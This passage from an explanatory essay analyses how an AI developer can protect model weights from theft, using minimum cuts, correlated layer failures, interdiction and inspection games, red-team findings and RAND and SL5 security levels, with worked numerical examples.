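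The number of flaws an attacker needs, *k*, also gives every flaw equal weight, although some are harder to find than others. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) analysed 380 zero-day attacks that Google recorded between 2014 and 2025. Errors in how programs handle memory caused almost 71% of them, and most of the affected systems were business software and security products. The record covers only attacks that somebody noticed, but it gives a reason to worry about a defence built from popular security products. If a design requires two flaws and an attacker has a 30% chance of holding each, independently, the attacker succeeds 9% of the time. A design that requires a single flaw in a small, carefully checked device might fail only 1% of the time, although its *k* is lower.

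An attacker who bribes an insider needs no software flaw. Wang and colleagues represent insiders as positions the attacker already holds, so the result depends on where the analyst places them. If every machine might have a disloyal user, no network is even 1-zero-day safe, and the measure cannot be used to tell a good design from a bad one.

### Several cuts in series

A company can raise *k* by adding another complete cut. If no single flaw can defeat or bypass both cuts, a thief needs at least two flaws to steal the weights.

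In the imaginary company, blocking the two exits from the weight store costs 13. The cheapest additional cut blocks the links from the supplier to the build pipeline and from the research cluster to the weight store. It costs 14, bringing the total to 27. But neither cut would stop the theft of a forgotten copy of the weights on the research cluster if that copy had its own way out.

For 16 units instead of 14, the company could block the link from the supplier to the build pipeline and both links into the research cluster. Unlike the 14-unit cut, this one holds where the exits fail. Blocking the exits as well brings the total cost to 29 units and leaves no open path even if the forgotten copy, the old maintenance tool on the laptop and the flaw in the build pipeline all exist at once.

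The company could also block the two links into the weight store for 17. It would then have three complete cuts for a total of 46, while guarding the three entrances costs 47 and provides only one complete cut.

The extra layers help less if they tend to fail together. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of getting past each of three layers. If the layers fail independently, the thief gets past all three with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. Now suppose that 2 of each layer's 10 percentage points come from one event that defeats every layer, and that the layers otherwise fail independently. The chance that all three fail rises to about 2.1%, roughly 20 times as high, and nearly all of that comes from the shared event.

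| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

With the shared cause, a fourth layer barely reduces the risk. If the shared cause is halved to 1 percentage point of each layer's 10% failure rate, the risk with three layers falls to about 1.1%. A company that already has three layers should therefore look for what they have in common before it buys another.

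An identity system that can reopen the links in all three cuts is an obvious candidate for a shared cause of failure. Putting one cut under separate control, or building it into hardware that no login can change, prevents the identity system from reopening that cut.

A supplier can be another. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires each network connection between facilities to have at least two encryption devices in series, made by different companies. This follows a US National Security Agency (NSA) practice called the "Rule of Two". If one manufacturer's device has a faulty update or hidden backdoor, the other device should still work. The standards text that the draft builds on warns that such variety adds complexity, which can lead staff to set up the equipment incorrectly.

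Using two suppliers helps less if their devices use the same cryptographic method, because a weakness in the mathematics would affect both. The draft partly addresses this by requiring all network traffic from a weight enclave to travel through hardened, alarmed conduit when it leaves the secure area, even if it is encrypted. A thief who could break the encryption would still have to reach the cable.

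Using a variety of software does not always add protection. Wang and colleagues describe three web servers that run the same software and all lead to the same protected machine. Giving each server different software does not raise *k*, because the attacker has to break only one of them. Variety helps when the attacker has to get past all the different products.

### Planning for an attacker who reacts

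In network interdiction, the defender blocks some links, and the attacker then takes the best route that remains. Examples include the Active Directory games in which a defender could block only five or ten links. When the defender is unsure which links exist, they assign each possible link a probability and look for the set of links to block that works best on average.

*Plan Interdiction Games* (2018) takes this approach, by default giving each machine a 3% chance that the attacker has a stolen login for it, based on a 2016 report on phishing. It also counts about 13% of published vulnerabilities as having been present and unknown long enough to serve as zero-days. Those rates describe ordinary companies, so a developer facing a foreign intelligence service would need to assume higher ones.

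Suppose that in the imaginary company, the forgotten copy has a 10% chance of existing, the maintenance tool and the pipeline flaw each have a 5% chance, and all three are independent.

| What the company blocks | Cost | Chance that a path stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The two exits | 13 | 10% |
| Supplier → build pipeline, and research cluster → weight store | 14 | 18.8% |
| Supplier → build pipeline, and both links into the research cluster | 16 | 9.8% |
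| The exits and the three links in the row above | 29 | 0% |
| The three entrances | 47 | 5% |

The 0% covers only the three omissions on the list. Still, the table shows that the company gets better protection for 29 than the entrances provide for 47, which a minimum cut on the original graph cannot show.

The best place to spend also depends on where the attacker starts and what counts as a loss. *The Impact of Network Design Interventions on CPS Security* (Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed, 2021) models a defender who divides a budget among the systems on an attacker's route. Each unit spent on a system multiplies the attacker's chance of capturing it by about 0.37. For a single chain of systems, the best allocation in this model puts the whole budget at the entrance, because every captured system causes a loss and stopping the attacker early prevents more losses. If only the weights matter,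 a unit spent anywhere on the chain has the same effect.

A second entrance changes where the company should spend. Suppose two routes share their last system and the company has two units to spend. Spending one unit on each entrance reduces each route's success rate to 37% of its original level, while spending both on the shared system reduces it to 14%. Oruganti and colleagues likewise found that part of the budget should move to the shared system, unless the entrances are worth more than the systems behind them. They assume that both sides know the whole graph, so this supports protecting choke points only where the company is confident that the routes meet.

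### Cut-The-Rope

*Cut-The-Rope*, by Rass, König and Panaousis, introduces a game in which the attacker may already be inside the network. The attacker starts at an unknown position and takes a random number of steps towards the target between inspections. At each inspection, the defender checks one node, for instance by removing malware or changing passwords. This stops an attacker who still has to pass through that node, at least for that round, but not one who is already beyond it. The defender loses for good if the attacker ever reaches the target, which fits the theft of model weights because nobody can take back a stolen copy.

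More frequent inspections can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of reaching the target. An attacker who averages two steps a day will average 14 between weekly inspections, and one who starts three steps from the target is almost certain to reach it before the next inspection. If the defender inspects twice a day, the same attacker averages one step between inspections and has about an 8% chance of reaching the target.

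The defender's best plan in this game is to guard a smallest cut. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* proves that if there are several, the one nearest the target is best. Suppose the only path to the target has five nodes before it, and the attacker is equally likely to be at any of them. Inspecting the fifth node stops an attacker at any of the five, while inspecting the second stops only an attacker at the first two. In the imaginary company, the best node to inspect is the weight store, which the company can inspect but can't remove.

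Because the attacker may start anywhere, the result already allows for missing links that lead to a position in the graph, but not for missing links that bypass the inspected nodes and reach the target. For example, a thief who takes the forgotten copy on the research cluster would never meet the inspectors at the weight store.

The proof also assumes that attackers move at the same pace on every path. When paths differ in difficulty, the best plan may leave a hard one unguarded, and for the MiR100 industrial robot the best set of inspections was not a cut. Routes to model weights differ enormously in difficulty, as RAND's scores show, so a developer can't rely on the theorem to choose protections, but it can still run the calculation with its own estimates. *Game-theoretic APT defense* (Rass, König and colleagues, 2023) found that the game's plans strongly outperformed simple rules such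 as guarding the shortest path. The assumed attacker speed mainly changed the estimated risk and hardly affected where to inspect.

### Learning from test attacks

A red team, a group that a company pays to attack it, can find links missing from the graph. RAND first calls for outside reviews at SL2. At SL3, it calls for an elite, well-funded external team that has access to the company's designs and code and also tests what an insider could do.

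When a red team finds a new link, the company should add it to the graph and recalculate the cut. Rass and colleagues recommend rerunning their analysis after every change to the graph. The company should also use the finding to estimate how many similar links exist where the team didn't look. If the team examines ten research clusters and finds forgotten copies of the weights on two, the company should assume that about a fifth of its other clusters also have one, until somebody checks.

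Some findings are more urgent than others. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an attacker needs four zero-days to reach the target. A known flaw in an unnecessary service on an administrator's machine reduces this to three, even though an ordinary attack graph shows the machine as unreachable. A known flaw in a file-transfer service elsewhere leaves the number at four, because the attacker never needs that service. A company that can fix only one of these flaws should fix the first, by removing the unnecessary service.

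A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that some route bypasses its cut, and that its red team would find such a route 60% of the time. After a test with no findings, the chance of a bypass falls to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%. If a second team with the same skill and independent methods also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 14%. But if the route depends on techniques that only a state has, the first team might find it just 10% of the time, and a test with no findings would lower the chance only from 50% to 47%.

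Two teams that work separately can also help estimate how many links are still missing. Suppose one finds 12 new links, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's links, so it probably found about half of all the new links. That suggests a total of 20, of which the teams have found 16. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

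### Watching steps that have to stay open

Some links have to stay open, such as the permissions staff need and the channel that carries answers to customers. The company can monitor them instead.

Minimum cuts are useful here too. *Dynamic Information Flow Tracking for Detection of Advanced Persistent Threats* (2020) studies a defence that marks suspicious data, follows it through a system and inspects it at chosen nodes. Inspections use resources, so the defender must choose where to make them. When neither side can do better by changing its plan alone, the defender inspects only nodes in a minimum cut, each with equal probability, and the attacker chooses paths that cross exactly one of them. *A Game Theoretic Approach for Dynamic Information Flow Tracking* (2018), which analyses attacks with a single stage, weights each node by the resources needed to mark and inspect data there. The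 minimum cut is then the set of nodes that covers every attack path using the fewest resources.

An alarm also has to come early enough for someone to act on it. Ngo looked for decoy placements that give defenders the most time to respond in the worst case. This favours alarms far from the target, whereas Cut-The-Rope favours inspections close to it. A thief has more ways around an early alarm, while nearly every remote thief has to pass an alarm at the exit, though by then the theft is almost over.

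A limit on outgoing data eases this conflict. An alarm that takes a day to investigate comes too late to stop a two-hour transfer. If the limit makes the transfer take more than a week, the company can monitor the one place that almost every remote theft has to pass through and still have time to stop it.

### A few strong controls or many different ones

RAND concludes from the range of attack vectors that "defenses need to be varied and comprehensive". The SL5 draft also calls for many defences, but it relies on the bandwidth cap to limit theft if the others fail. A company with unlimited money could follow both, but on a fixed budget, money spent on the cap is unavailable for vetting staff or checking suppliers.

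Very different attacks can end with the same network transfer, where one control would stop them all, so the number of attack vectors alone doesn't support RAND's conclusion that protections must be varied. Varied protections are necessary where attack routes don't meet, as with a stolen drive or an imitation model trained on the original model's answers.

Suppose there are ten routes to the weights, eight ending with a network transfer and two with a stolen drive. Each route works 40% of the time against an unprotected company. The table compares three hypothetical ways of spending the same budget.

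| What the budget buys | Success rate, route chosen at random | Success rate, best route chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Broad measures that halve the success of every route | 20% | 20% |
| A strict cap that cuts network routes to 2% | 9.6% | 40% |
| A looser cap that cuts network routes to 5%, and guards who cut physical routes to 10% | 6% | 10% |

The strict cap works well against thieves who don't look for alternatives but does nothing against one who notices that the drives are unguarded. This supports RAND's warning about concentrating on one kind of attack, but the best option is still a small set of controls chosen to cover every way out. Even if there were a 10% chance that the looser cap didn't work at all, a thief who always found the best route would succeed only 13% of the time, compared with 20% against the broad measures.

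Broad measures could be the better choice at another company. Two exits are easy to guard, but a developer with copies of the weights at a dozen cloud providers may have too many to cap. Broad measures also protect things that a cap doesn't. The SL5 draft aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft, and to protect research and training data along with the weights. A cap on outbound data wouldn't stop a spy from damaging a model, because sabotage doesn't require moving terabytes out of the building.

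The two documents differ less than this comparison suggests. Thiergart and colleagues state that SL5 needs many controls beyond those in the draft, including most of those in existing high-security standards. The draft already requires double-doored entrances that let people through one at a time, shielding against leaked radio signals, a ban on wireless devices and close monitoring of staff. RAND includes two independent security layers and "aggressively reducing the attack surface" (leaving attackers fewer places to try) at SL3, and hardware limits on output rate at SL4.

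RAND's priorities also change with the attacker. At SL2 it mainly wants to leave no blind spots, so it starts with common weaknesses such as poor passwords and unprotected email. A company that still has those weaknesses should fix them before it orders special network hardware, because amateurs can exploit them today. The SL5 draft is designed to stop an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. Such an attacker will probably find a way into a large company however many entrances it guards, so controls near the weights become more valuable.

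Priorities can depend on lead time as well as effectiveness per unit of cost. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and new chip features, so that a developer could move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company can tighten its password rules in a few weeks, but it may have to ask a chip maker for a security feature years before needing it.
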